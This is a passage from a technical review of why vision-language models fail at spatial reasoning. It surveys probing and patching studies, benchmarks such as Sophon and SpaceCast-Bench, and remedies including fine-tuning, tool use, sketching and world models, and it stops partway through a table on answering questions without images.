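OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. Finishing the game requires navigating many connected areas, but it is weak evidence of spatial memory unless readers know whether the harness supplied a map, the player's coordinates or saved notes.

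François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, from the Standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra's run cost $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

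Tools made for one game do not help much on others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

### What the grid worlds show about vision

The Decoder takes Opus 4.6's high score on the known game as a sign that poor perception of the board was not what held models back. This is reasonable for that game, because a model that could not tell where things were would have had trouble playing so efficiently. So the failure on the other game more likely came from not discovering the rules.

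ARC Prize's definitions of its two harnesses describe how a model keeps its notes and reasoning, but not whether it receives the board as an image or as text. The input format affects how to interpret a high score. A text grid gives the model the exact position of every cell, so the model does not need vision. If the board is an image, the model has to read it, but it does not have to judge perspective or hidden depth because the grid is flat.

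Claude Opus 5 translated some ARC-AGI-3 games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's summary of ARC Prize's analysis. On a grid, a model can calculate where a reflected object will be because each cell has exact coordinates. In a photograph of a room, it would first have to estimate the coordinates, and errors in such estimates sent Fable 5's drone into a wall. A score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of such games and plan within them, but very weak evidence that it can judge distances in a photograph.

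## Where in the model the failures arise

The exact-text control can show that a model has trouble getting information out of an image, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Liu's large grids, but not which part of the model causes the trouble. The vision encoder may drop the information, the projector may blur it, or the language model may receive it intact and fail to use it.

There are five main explanations, and each predicts a different experimental result.

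| Explanation | What goes wrong | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the encoder | The encoder's output doesn't record where things are | Positions cannot be recovered from the output, and a different encoder improves the answers |
| Lost on the way in | The projector or the order of the visual tokens blurs position | Positions can be recovered before the projector but not after it, and better position codes help |
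| Present but unused | The answer doesn't depend on information that the language model has | Positions can be recovered deep inside the language model while answers are wrong, and retraining that part alone corrects them |
| Overridden by language habits | The model gives its usual answer whatever the image shows | Wrong answers match what the model says without the image |
| Rarely taught | Training text seldom states spatial facts | Two copies of a model, trained with and without such facts, perform differently |

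Scarce training data is compatible with any of the other four explanations, because it would explain why a fault develops, while they describe where or how it occurs.

### How a probe works

As a model processes an image, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. To test whether these record a fact, such as which side an object is on, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that sees only the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, write as

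$$\hat{y}=W\mathbf{h}+b$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one point in the model, *W* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and *ŷ* contains a score for each possible answer. If the probe also predicts correctly on new images, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations.

A model may not use the information about an object's position that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) when an object is on the right and (3, −1) when it is on the left. A probe that reads the second number is always correct. If the rest of the model uses only the first number, which is always 3, it gives the same answer every time and is correct only half the time, assuming left and right are equally common.

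Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations and checking whether its answer changes. In activation patching, they replace the activations at one point in the model with those from another image. In the example, replacing −1 with 1 would leave the answer unchanged, showing that the model doesn't use the second number. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly.

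In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked ten open models which quarter of a picture contained an object. Building on earlier work, they calculated the average activations for each quarter at the word naming the object, then pushed the activations from one average towards another. The position signal was already available in the early layers, but pushing it there had almost no effect on the answer, and the same push began to change answers only in the middle and later layers. The push was five times the natural difference between the averages, so the experiment is better evidence of where position can influence the answer than of how much it normally does.

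### Sophon's coloured points

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested VLMs on pictures with nothing familiar in them. Each picture shows a cloud of 30 to 60 blue points and a red copy that has been shifted, scaled or rotated. The points lie on a line, on an ordinary *x*–*y* grid or on a polar grid, which gives each point's distance from the centre and its angle. Most questions have two possible answers, such as moving the red points left or right to match the blue ones.

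The table compares accuracy on Sophon with accuracy on BLINK Spatial, an older test that uses photographs.

| | Sophon | BLINK Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.7% | 68.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on the photographs but scores near chance on the points. Thirty untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight question types and 71% on the eighth.

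Gazak and colleagues conclude that the older tests let models rely on familiar objects and scenes. They say the open models score 85–94% on those tests, but that range is much more accurate for some models than for others. LLaVA-NeXT scored only 41% to 69% on the three older tests they ran, so its low Sophon score is less surprising.

### The argument for a routing fault

According to Gazak and colleagues, the open models have the information they need but fail to route it to the answer. Linear probes on five vision encoders identified the direction of the change with 83–85% accuracy. In the language models, probes at the point where the answer begins told left from right with 80–86% accuracy, even in the last layer. Yet the models themselves scored the correct direction word higher than its opposite only 48–51% of the time.

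A control experiment replaced the image with the points' exact coordinates as text, to test whether the language model could do the task without the image. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% on whether two clouds of points on a line were aligned, and from 41% to 85% on which way to move the red points.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining different parts of the models. Gazak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable adjustments to a model without changing its original weights. Training on 1,000 Sophon examples raised accuracy by 25 to 35 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 80.2%, about the level of the frontier models, while the accuracy of probes on its encoder changed by less than one point.

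The next table shows accuracy on a balanced set of questions when the researchers trained only one part of each model.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | Idefics3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Projector | 49.1% | 51.9% | 43.0% |
| Language model, except its last five layers | 82.5% | 86.1% | 70.8% |

Training only the last five layers of the language model achieved at most 17% of the gain from training all of it. In another test, the researchers trained the encoder and the language model together, then deleted some of the adjustments. Deleting those in the encoder changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while deleting those in the earlier layers of the language model returned it to its level before training.

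### How well the argument holds up

These results make it unlikely that the encoder discards the direction of a simple shift, and they show that the language model is where retraining helps. It is less certain that the models already had the ability and lacked only a way to use it in their answers.

The text control removes the need to see, but it also makes the comparison easier. If the blue points are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and the red points are at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the text lists each colour's points in order, so the model can subtract 0.2 from 0.3 and conclude that the red points must move left. With the image, it first has to separate two overlapping clouds and compare them as wholes. Gazak and colleagues call the remaining calculation trivial, so the control shows that the language model can do an easy comparison once the points are listed in order.

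A linear probe can also compute part of the answer itself. The direction of a shift depends only on whether the average red position is to the left or right of the average blue one. If the activations record both averages, the probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model never does.

On the encoders, the probes reached 97–100% for shifts and changes of scale but only 57–78% for rotation. This may be because telling clockwise from counterclockwise requires matching individual red and blue points, which is much harder to do with a weighted sum. The encoders may have lost some information about rotation, or they may hold it in a form that these probes cannot extract.

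Training did not solve rotation either. After training on 1,000 rotation examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still told clockwise from counterclockwise with 51% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%. The pictures contain the information, since people's estimates of the angle on the polar grid correlated with the true angles at 0.69. The estimates of the best model, GPT-5.4, correlated at 0.47.

Training seems not to have opened a general route from vision to language, because its benefit carried over only partly to similar questions. Training on the *x*–*y* grid alone raised Qwen's accuracy on that grid to 93.0% but barely changed its accuracy on the polar grid, which went from 50.8% to 51.7%. Training on the polar grid raised accuracy on the *x*–*y* grid from 55.4% to 77.6%. New colours lowered the trained models' accuracy by 11 to 30 points. Gazak and colleagues accept that the improvement is narrow.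 The training may have taught the models to link certain patterns with certain words, which would also fit the explanation that spatial facts are rare in training data.

The location of the fault is also imprecise, because the layers that Gazak and colleagues trained successfully make up more than four fifths of each language model. They examined the internals of only open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A question about a single shift is far simpler than working out what another person can see in a crowded room.

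### Changing the encoder and the position codes

If encoders are the main problem, replacing one should improve spatial answers. Alam and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced its CLIP encoder, which was trained to match whole images with captions, with three alternatives. One of them, AIMv2, was trained to generate image patches as well as text, which should preserve more local detail. Alam and colleagues also trained versions of the model with two-dimensional position codes, which record each patch's row and column separately.

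*Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, March 2026) repeats the same table of spatial results, so the two papers count as one experiment. The table below gives some of those scores in percent, with Qwen2.5-VL for comparison.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP with 2D positions | AIMv2 | AIMv2 with 2D positions | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 46.8 | 29.0 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 89.1 |
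| VSR (spatial relations) | 55.8 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 89.1 |
| CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | 49.0 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 75.4 |
| MMVP (image pairs that CLIP confuses) | 57.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 77.0 |
| TopViewRS (maps seen from above) | 38.4 | 28.3 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 45.6 |

The largest gain, 27 points with AIMv2, is in counting, which does not require knowing where objects are relative to one another. On VSR, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a picture is true, AIMv2 and two-dimensional positions together added 4.5 points, bringing the score to 60.3%. That is still a weak result, since guessing would score about 50%.

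The original CLIP version scored higher than every alternative on the last three tests. Both papers report that AIMv2 has the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D, which contradicts their table. Two-dimensional positions lowered the CLIP version's score on four of these five tests.

Encoder choice affects some visual abilities, but these results don't suggest that a better encoder or better position codes would fix spatial reasoning in general. A gain from switching encoders also doesn't show that the old encoder had lost the information, because the new one may present it in a form that the language model can use more easily. Probing both encoders would help to separate these possibilities, and Alam and colleagues list it as future work.

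The two papers also disagree about where the position codes were added. The January paper concludes that they were added to the image encoder, while the March paper places them where the model combines image and text. This matters because only a change after the encoder would directly test whether position is lost on the way into the language model. Both papers used images of 256 by 256 pixels, and Alam and colleagues have not yet tested how resolution affects the results. Qwen2.5-VL's much higher scores do not settle the matter either, because the model differs from LLaVA in its training data as well as its design.

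### Binding an object to its place

To say that the red square is on the left, a model must connect the colour and the position to the same object. Researchers call this binding. A model that registers "red", "blue", "left" and "right" but connects them wrongly will give the wrong answer.

Cui and colleagues studied binding in five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They showed the models simple pictures of three objects in a row or column and trained probes on the visual tokens the projector produced. The probes identified each object's place in the order almost perfectly, so the projector preserved position information, at least for these pictures.

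Background tokens also carried information about the objects' positions, in strips running through each object. To test whether the models used it, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right strips of tokens with those from another picture while keeping the colours the same. The models then named the square on the opposite side. Swapping only the tokens covering the squares did not reliably change the answer, so the models relied on the background as well.

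Removing position information from the visual tokens sharply reduced accuracy, but it stayed above chance. In its middle layers, the language model partly rebuilt the order of the objects. The encoder is therefore the main source of position information in these models, and the language model provides a backup.

Cui and colleagues then strengthened the position signal in all visual tokens of ordinary photographs. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 53% to 72% and Qwen2-VL-2B's from 60% to 82%. This corrected 40% and 54% of their failures, while a random change corrected 10% and 13%. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the strength separately for each question. Still, the improvement suggests that in many of these failures the encoder had recorded the position, but too weakly for the language model to use.

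This result only partly fits Sophon. Strengthening the encoder's signal helped with photographs, but training the encoder alone did almost nothing for most models on Sophon. This may be because the questions about photographs involved the relative positions of two separate objects, while Sophon requires comparing two overlapping clouds of points.

A model can also represent where two objects are and still confuse their roles. "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" have opposite answers for the same picture. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) found separate signals for an object's location and for its role in the question. In the three models examined, location information passed from the image to the objects' names in the question and then to the answer. Strengthening the role signal improved accuracy on photographs in most settings.

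A lower score on paired questions is not always evidence of additional inconsistency, however. One LLaVA model answered 88.9% of single questions about photographs correctly, but only 78.3% of pairs in which the two objects had swapped places. If its errors were independent and both versions were equally hard, it would get 0.889² ≈ 79% of the pairs right, which is close to its actual score.

Too little attention to the image also does not fully explain the failures. Attention is the mechanism by which tokens take in information from one another. Gazak and colleagues found that in the most visually focused layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 42–49% of the attention from the question's words went to the image. In one of these layers, the share was higher than usual on a set of rotation questions that the model always got wrong.

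### Favourite answers

Some models give the same answer whatever the picture shows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions in one Sophon test. Song and colleagues found that two language models working from written descriptions nearly always answered "left" or "above". This gave them 50% accuracy, but they never answered both questions in a pair correctly.

A constant answer does not show that a language habit displaced better information. The model may be unable to tell which way the points have turned and so fall back on a default word, and the probes found only a weak rotation signal. Questions where the picture contradicts common knowledge, such as one showing an animal with an extra leg, would provide better evidence. *Vision language models are biased* (2026), which Gazak and colleagues cite, attributed 75.7% of errors to expectations from common knowledge.

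The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. When Gazak and colleagues offered six direction words instead of two, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on whether points should move inwards or outwards fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. Adjusted for chance, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.11. Part of the drop came from the scoring software, which counted the last direction word in a response as the answer.

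Wang and Xu found that the prompt "Let's think step by step" largely blocked the immediate effect of their position signal in eight of ten models. Asking the model to describe where it saw the object restored the effect in all eight. Changing the signal still lowered the accuracy of full written answers in several models, so the signal had not disappeared. These results support the view that models often have spatial information but use it only under some conditions.

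### Which explanations can be true together

A model may get a spatial fact wrong because the encoder loses the information, or because the language model receives it but doesn't use it. Only one of these can be true of a given fact in a given picture, but both can occur across different facts. The evidence favours unused information for simple shifts, while for rotation the encoder may be part of the problem. Cui and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate case, in which the information survives but is too weak for the language model to use.

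Of the explanations considered here, loss of position in the projector or the token order has the least support. The probes recovered position after the projector, and two-dimensional codes gave mixed results. But the probes had to distinguish only three positions, so they cannot rule out a loss of fine detail, such as exactly where a thin line ends.

Language habits are compatible with every other explanation, because a model may fall back on them when information is missing, weak or unused. None of these studies trained models from scratch that differed only in whether their data included spatial descriptions, so the role of training data is still a plausible conjecture.

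Outside researchers can compare the answers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, but they cannot read the models' activations or retrain individual parts. When Claude Opus 4.6 received coordinates in place of a picture, its accuracy on alignment along a line rose from 76% to 100%. The errors it made with the picture could have arisen anywhere between the encoder and the answer.

A model's written explanations are only limited evidence of where a failure arises. In Sophon, Opus's descriptions mentioned the correct direction 84% of the time, but in a third of those cases it gave a different final answer. Opus may have had the right information and not used it, though counting any mention of the correct direction is a lenient test. Similarly, the "perception errors" in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* do not show that the vision encoder failed, because those labels are based on the models' answers.

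Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones. Wang and Xu tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, and their results changed with size even within one model family. With the step-by-step prompt, their position signal still changed the immediate answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B but had almost no effect on those of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

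## Training, tools and world models as remedies

A remedy can give a model an ability it lacked or a way to work around the lack. Similarly, a person who judges distances badly can practise or carry a tape measure. The tape measure is better for most jobs because it is more accurate than any eye, but it can't help someone catch a ball.

The difference matters most when time is short. With tools, Claude Opus 5 took a median of 72 steps per question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. If each step took two seconds, an answer would take 144 seconds, and a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 72 metres before the answer arrived. An engineer who has a model check a wiring plan overnight can ignore such a delay. The difference also matters when the task changes, because a method that works for one kind of question may not work for another.

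### Training on eight million spatial examples

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, trained existing VLMs on about 8.5 million questions and answers, most of them spatial, without changing the models' architecture. The team, from the Chinese company SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University, calls the resulting models SenseNova-SI. About 3.3 million examples came from existing spatial datasets, and 0.6 million were general questions about pictures. The team generated the other 4.5 million from annotated 3D scenes, emphasizing perspective-taking, which earlier datasets had mostly left out. Each model trained for about three days on 128 GPUs.

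The table shows scores for InternVL3-8B, an open model, before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 94.5 |
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| MMSI-Bench (several images) | 28.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 97.2 |
| SITE (mixed spatial tasks) | 41.1 | 47.7 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| EmbSpatial (scenes from a first-person view) | 76.3 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 90.3 |

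The training data included MindCube's own training set, so the 44-point gain on MindCube is not evidence of transfer. Some of the gain doesn't depend on vision. In a control test without images, the trained model scored 52.5%, which is higher than the original model's score with images. It had apparently learned to guess likely answers from the wording of the questions. Including the images raised its score by another 33 points, so it used them too.

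SITE is a better test of transfer because it draws on more than thirty datasets and contains many abstract questions. Cai and colleagues chose it to measure generalization. The model gained 6.6 points on SITE but lost 4.3 on EmbSpatial.

In smaller experiments, Cai and colleagues trained models on a single dataset and tested them on different tasks. Training models to match a first-person view of an activity with an outside view made them better at finding paths through mazes and working out where cameras stood. These tasks all require changing viewpoint, so the models seem to have learned something more general than the format of the training questions.

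The trained model also controlled a simulated robot arm, without any practice on that task. Training raised its success rate from 10.4% to 16.6% with the standard prompt, and from 20.8% to 33.3% with a prompt that gave extra help in identifying the objects. These are relative gains of about 60%, but the percentages fit a set of only 48 tasks, which would mean the model completed three more tasks with the standard prompt and six more with the extra help. GPT-4o did better with both prompts, at 37.5% and 45.8%.

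Each additional batch of data helped less than the one before, and Cai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level. Teaching models to reason in words did not help. After training on questions about relative direction, models that wrote a chain of thought scored between 17.0 and 31.8 on VSI-Bench, depending on the format of the chain, while a model trained only on the answers scored 40.6.

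### How far the training carries over

A later version of SenseNova-SI scored highest of the six specially trained models in *SpaceCast-Bench*, the test about changes to furnished rooms, but its 29.1% was close to guessing. InternVL3.5-8B, a general model, scored slightly higher, at 30.4%. When the whole room turned, SenseNova-SI correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions about directions from an object's own standpoint. Like Qwen3-VL-4B, it was probably rotating the answer along with the room.

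*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks described in text, also reports that specialised spatial models generally did worse than, or about as well as, general models of the same size. The paper suggests that the specialised models' training data may be too narrow, or that spatial training may make them forget some of the general knowledge needed to understand detailed descriptions. A text-only test puts models trained on pictures at a disadvantage, but SpaceCast-Bench gave a similar result with photographs.

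Very narrow training transfers worst. In *PureSpace*, the benchmark of abstract solids, Li and colleagues found that models specialised in one task could excel at it but were nearly random on the others. SenseNova-SI's training was much broader, which probably explains why it improved somewhat on SITE. Yet training on millions of examples did not prepare it for questions about furniture that moves.

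The SpaceCast-Bench team also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on new questions of the same 16 types about different rooms. The table shows the model's scores after supervised training, in which it learns from correct answers, and after reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

| | SpaceCast-Bench | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 33.5 |
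| Supervised training, in stages | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.7 | 37.7 |

After supervised training, this small model overtook Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had led the main test with 58.0%. But it gained only about a seventh as much on the other benchmarks. Li and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, so the improvement came from the later parts of the model, as it did in Sophon's fine-tuning.

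Reinforcement learning barely improved the score on SpaceCast-Bench, yet it helped almost as much on the other tests, including a 14-point gain on MindCube. A large gain on the trained task is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned about space in general.

### Cropping, rotating and measuring

A model with access to tools can write code that crops part of a picture, enlarges it and returns it as a new image. If each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a road sign measuring 96 by 96 pixels fills nine tokens. Enlarged four times in each direction, the sign fills 144. The enlargement adds no detail that the file didn't contain, but it lets the encoder use more tokens to represent the sign. If software shrank the picture before the model received it, cropping from the original file also restores lost detail.

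Code can rotate a picture too, which helped Gemini 3.8 Flash correct its readings of large grids. Code can also extract more video frames around an important moment and measure distances, for example by subtracting the pixel coordinates of one edge from those of another.

Guo and colleagues tested four models with such tools on 388 questions from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

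| Model | Without tools | With tools | Questions gained | Questions lost | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 112 | 30 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 96 | 30 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% | 63 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% | 53 | 28 | 14 |

All four models improved with tools, but each also got about 30 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Some of these changes would happen in any second attempt, because a model's answers vary between runs. The Claude models improved more, but they used over 42,000 chain-of-thought tokens per question, compared with about 2,000 for Astra.

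Tools help most when the evidence is visible but easy to miss. For one question, Astra had to explain why a man approaches a couple in a low-resolution, 20-minute film. Without tools, it answered that he had noticed the woman watching him through opera glasses. With tools, it arranged frames from the film on one sheet, found the relevant few seconds and enlarged them. It then correctly answered that the woman had dropped her handkerchief.

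### The error that tools did not reduce

Total failures across the four models fell from 944 to 759. The table shows the change for some of the causes Guo and colleagues distinguished.

| Cause of the error | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 | −37% |
| Missing the decisive cue | 154 | 110 | −29% |
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
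| Misreading which way something faces | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Misidentifying an object or person | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Taking overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 | −1% |
| Misjudging a line of sight | 22 | 27 | +23% |

With the tools, each type of perception and latent inference error became 19% to 37% less common, except for mistaking overlap for alignment. The tools fixed 24% of those failures, or about 24 cases, but roughly as many new ones appeared. Some of the new cases may be questions that the model had previously failed for another reason.

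Cropping and enlarging a photograph adds no depth information, so it doesn't help with this error. Measuring can make the error worse by making a wrong answer look exact. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered in all three attempts that a lightbulb hanging above a bald man would land behind him if it fell.

With tools, the model found the bulb's horizontal position in pixels and drew a vertical line down the picture at that point. The line crossed the man's head, so the model concluded that the bulb would hit him. It had noted that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him, but ruled this out after misreading how the light fell on his face. The measurement was precise, but it only showed where the bulb and the head overlapped in the picture.

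A second photograph from another position, or a depth sensor, would supply the missing information. In SpaceCast-Bench, an overhead picture of the room helped general models, but much less than the written description of the room's structure did. A robot can often get such information by moving its camera, which is not an option for someone who has only one photograph.

### Drawing before answering

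People often sketch to solve a spatial problem. Some models can do something similar, because they both read and generate images. A model solving a maze, for instance, can draw the path so far, read its own drawing and then choose the next move.

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing helps seven open models answer 3,000 visual questions. The models answered the questions both directly and after drawing. Drawing lowered six models' overall scores by 0.1 to 8 points and raised Bagel's by 0.3. The effect varied much more between tasks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct for direct answers, then the percentage correct after drawing.

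| Model | All questions | Mazes | Sliding puzzles | Spatial questions with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 35.8 / 36.1 | 2.1 / 28.1 | 0.9 / 19.5 | 26 / 25 |
| Show-o2 | 31.6 / 26.6 | 14.2 / 17.8 | 13.7 / 18.3 | 27 / 30 |
| OneCAT-3B | 31.2 / 28.8 | 8.4 / 7.4 | 11.2 / 3.1 | 32 / 39 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.2 / 24.2 | 13.4 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 0.7 | 12 / 27 |

In a sliding puzzle, every move changes where the tiles are. If a model draws the board correctly after each move, it doesn't have to keep track of the positions any other way. But if a drawing puts one tile in the wrong place, every later move starts from a false position. Drawing therefore helped Bagel a great deal on these puzzles, but it cut the share that Ovis-U1 solved from a third to almost none.

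Drawing can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ovis-U1 got 90% of chart questions right when it answered directly, but only 32% after drawing. A redrawn chart may change the height of a bar or garble a number, which leaves the model with two conflicting charts. Bagel's accuracy on charts hardly changed (92% and 91%), although GPT-4o graded its chart drawings only 1.96 out of 5 for matching what was asked, so Bagel probably relied on the original chart.

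Whether drawing pays off thus depends on how often the sketch is right and how much a wrong one misleads. If a model answers correctly with probability *d* without a sketch, *a* with a correct sketch and *b* with a wrong one, drawing helps only when the share of correct sketches *q* satisfies

$$q\,a+(1-q)\,b>d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{d-b}{a-b}$$

assuming that *a* is greater than *b*. Suppose a model gets 50% right without a sketch, 60% with a correct one and 20% with a wrong one. Then at least three quarters of its sketches must be correct before drawing is worth the trouble. On a puzzle that it can hardly solve without drawing, even unreliable sketches can help.

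Sketches that follow instructions well do not always help a model answer spatial questions. When GPT-4o worked with OpenAI's image generator, its sketches scored 4.35 out of 5 for matching what was asked, but its accuracy was 27%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o alone. A Gemini model working with Nano Banana Pro had the highest overall score, 60.8%, but Wen and colleagues report no run of the same Gemini model without drawing, so how much the pictures helped is unknown. Most of the other models were small, and newer generators make fewer mistakes.

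One way to avoid faulty sketches is to calculate the picture. For PureSpace, Li and colleagues built a system in which one module records the shape of a solid and a language model works out the change of viewpoint. A renderer then draws the solid from the new position, and a VLM picks the matching answer. The system substantially improved results on all three tasks, but the renderer performs the rotation, so the VLM itself has not learned to do it. The method also needs a correct record of the shape, which is much harder to get from a photograph of a cluttered room.

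### Three kinds of world model

A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Mint traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Developers disagree about what an artificial world model should predict. Google's Project Genie generates video, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs builds three-dimensional spaces, and Yann LeCun wants a model that predicts an abstract description of what happens.

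In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, which turns a picture or a short text into a scene that the user can move through. Google hopes that robots and other AI systems will be able to practise in such scenes, because real-world practice is slow and expensive. Mint reported that the simulation starts to break down after 60 seconds. Genie also doesn't create a place, such as the next aisle of a shop, until the user gets there, which makes it hard to simulate a complex building or let several users share one. A robot that practised in these scenes would still need testing in a real shop.

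World Labs' system, Marble, generates the whole space at the start, so areas out of view already exist and stay the same when the user looks away. The Decoder reported in *The scientist who taught AI to see now wants it to understand* that an early prototype had trouble keeping its scenes consistent. Mint later described Marble's worlds as complete, consistent and able to hold several users at once. World Labs is offering Marble to architects, who could use it to walk through a building before it is built.

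A persistent 3D space solves only part of the problem. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that Li's definition of a world model includes how objects respond to force. A 3D model of a kitchen can show where a cup stands without predicting whether the cup will tip over when someone pulls the tablecloth. The published accounts of Marble show that it can build places, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict events in them.

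### Predicting without drawing every pixel

LeCun's approach, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), avoids generating pictures. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames per second and 1,280 by 720 pixels contain about 221 million pixels. Most of them, such as those showing the grain of a table, have no bearing on whether a cup will fall. A JEPA converts each observation into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list. In a simple form, training reduces the error

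$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert P(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert^{2}$$

Here $x_t$ is what the system observes now, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $x_{t+1}$ is what it observes next. *E* is the encoder that produces the lists, and *P* is the predictor. Because the error compares lists and not pictures, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But an encoder that produced the same list for everything would have an error of zero, so training needs a safeguard against this.

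To plan, the system can run several possible action sequences through the predictor and choose the one that ends closest to the goal. LeCun also wants such models to predict further ahead, much as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella considers the afternoon's weather without picturing every second of the walk.

LeCun has worked on this idea since 2022, and it has produced some results with robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper he co-wrote at Meta, describes a model that learned from video and then planned the movements of robot arms as they picked up and put down objects in laboratories where it had not trained. This demonstrated planning with abstract predictions, but on short and simple tasks. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to develop the approach at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company's first announced partner is Nabla, a health technology company. In the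 first half of 2026, press accounts still described Advanced Machine Intelligence's general planning system as a goal.

Others think that language models already contain world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a language model amounts to learning one. Mint cites a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and by altering it they could change the position on which the model based its output. This is good evidence that a model can learn to represent something it was never shown. However, an Othello board has just 64 squares, and the moves determine what is on each one, whereas a few photographs of a room leave much of its layout uncertain.

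SpaceCast-Bench partly tests whether a separate world model would improve a VLM's answers. Generated pictures or video of the changed room helped VLMs much less, and less consistently, than a written description of the original room. The pictures came from image editors and the video from a small video generator, so the result is weak evidence about Genie, Marble or a JEPA.

Faulty pictures caused only some of the errors. Even when a picture showed the change correctly, a VLM still had to match it with the original photographs, and it often answered wrongly. A better world model would not remove this matching step, but a robot planner that uses the model's predictions directly, as in V-JEPA 2, does not need it.

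## What the test scores show and how fast they rise

Training on millions of spatial examples raised InternVL3-8B's score from 42.1 to 68.8 on VSI-Bench, which tests how well models remember spaces shown in video. The model may have become better at judging space, or it may have learned which answers tend to be correct on the test. To measure progress with scores, we need to know how much of each score depends on the visual input.

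### Answering without the picture

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models from 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks, without the images or any mention that they were missing. The models often described pictures that did not exist and reasoned from them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical and three were general, so the study did not directly measure spatial tests.

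The researchers then cleaned three of the benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. The table shows accuracy with images, in percent, before and after this step.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
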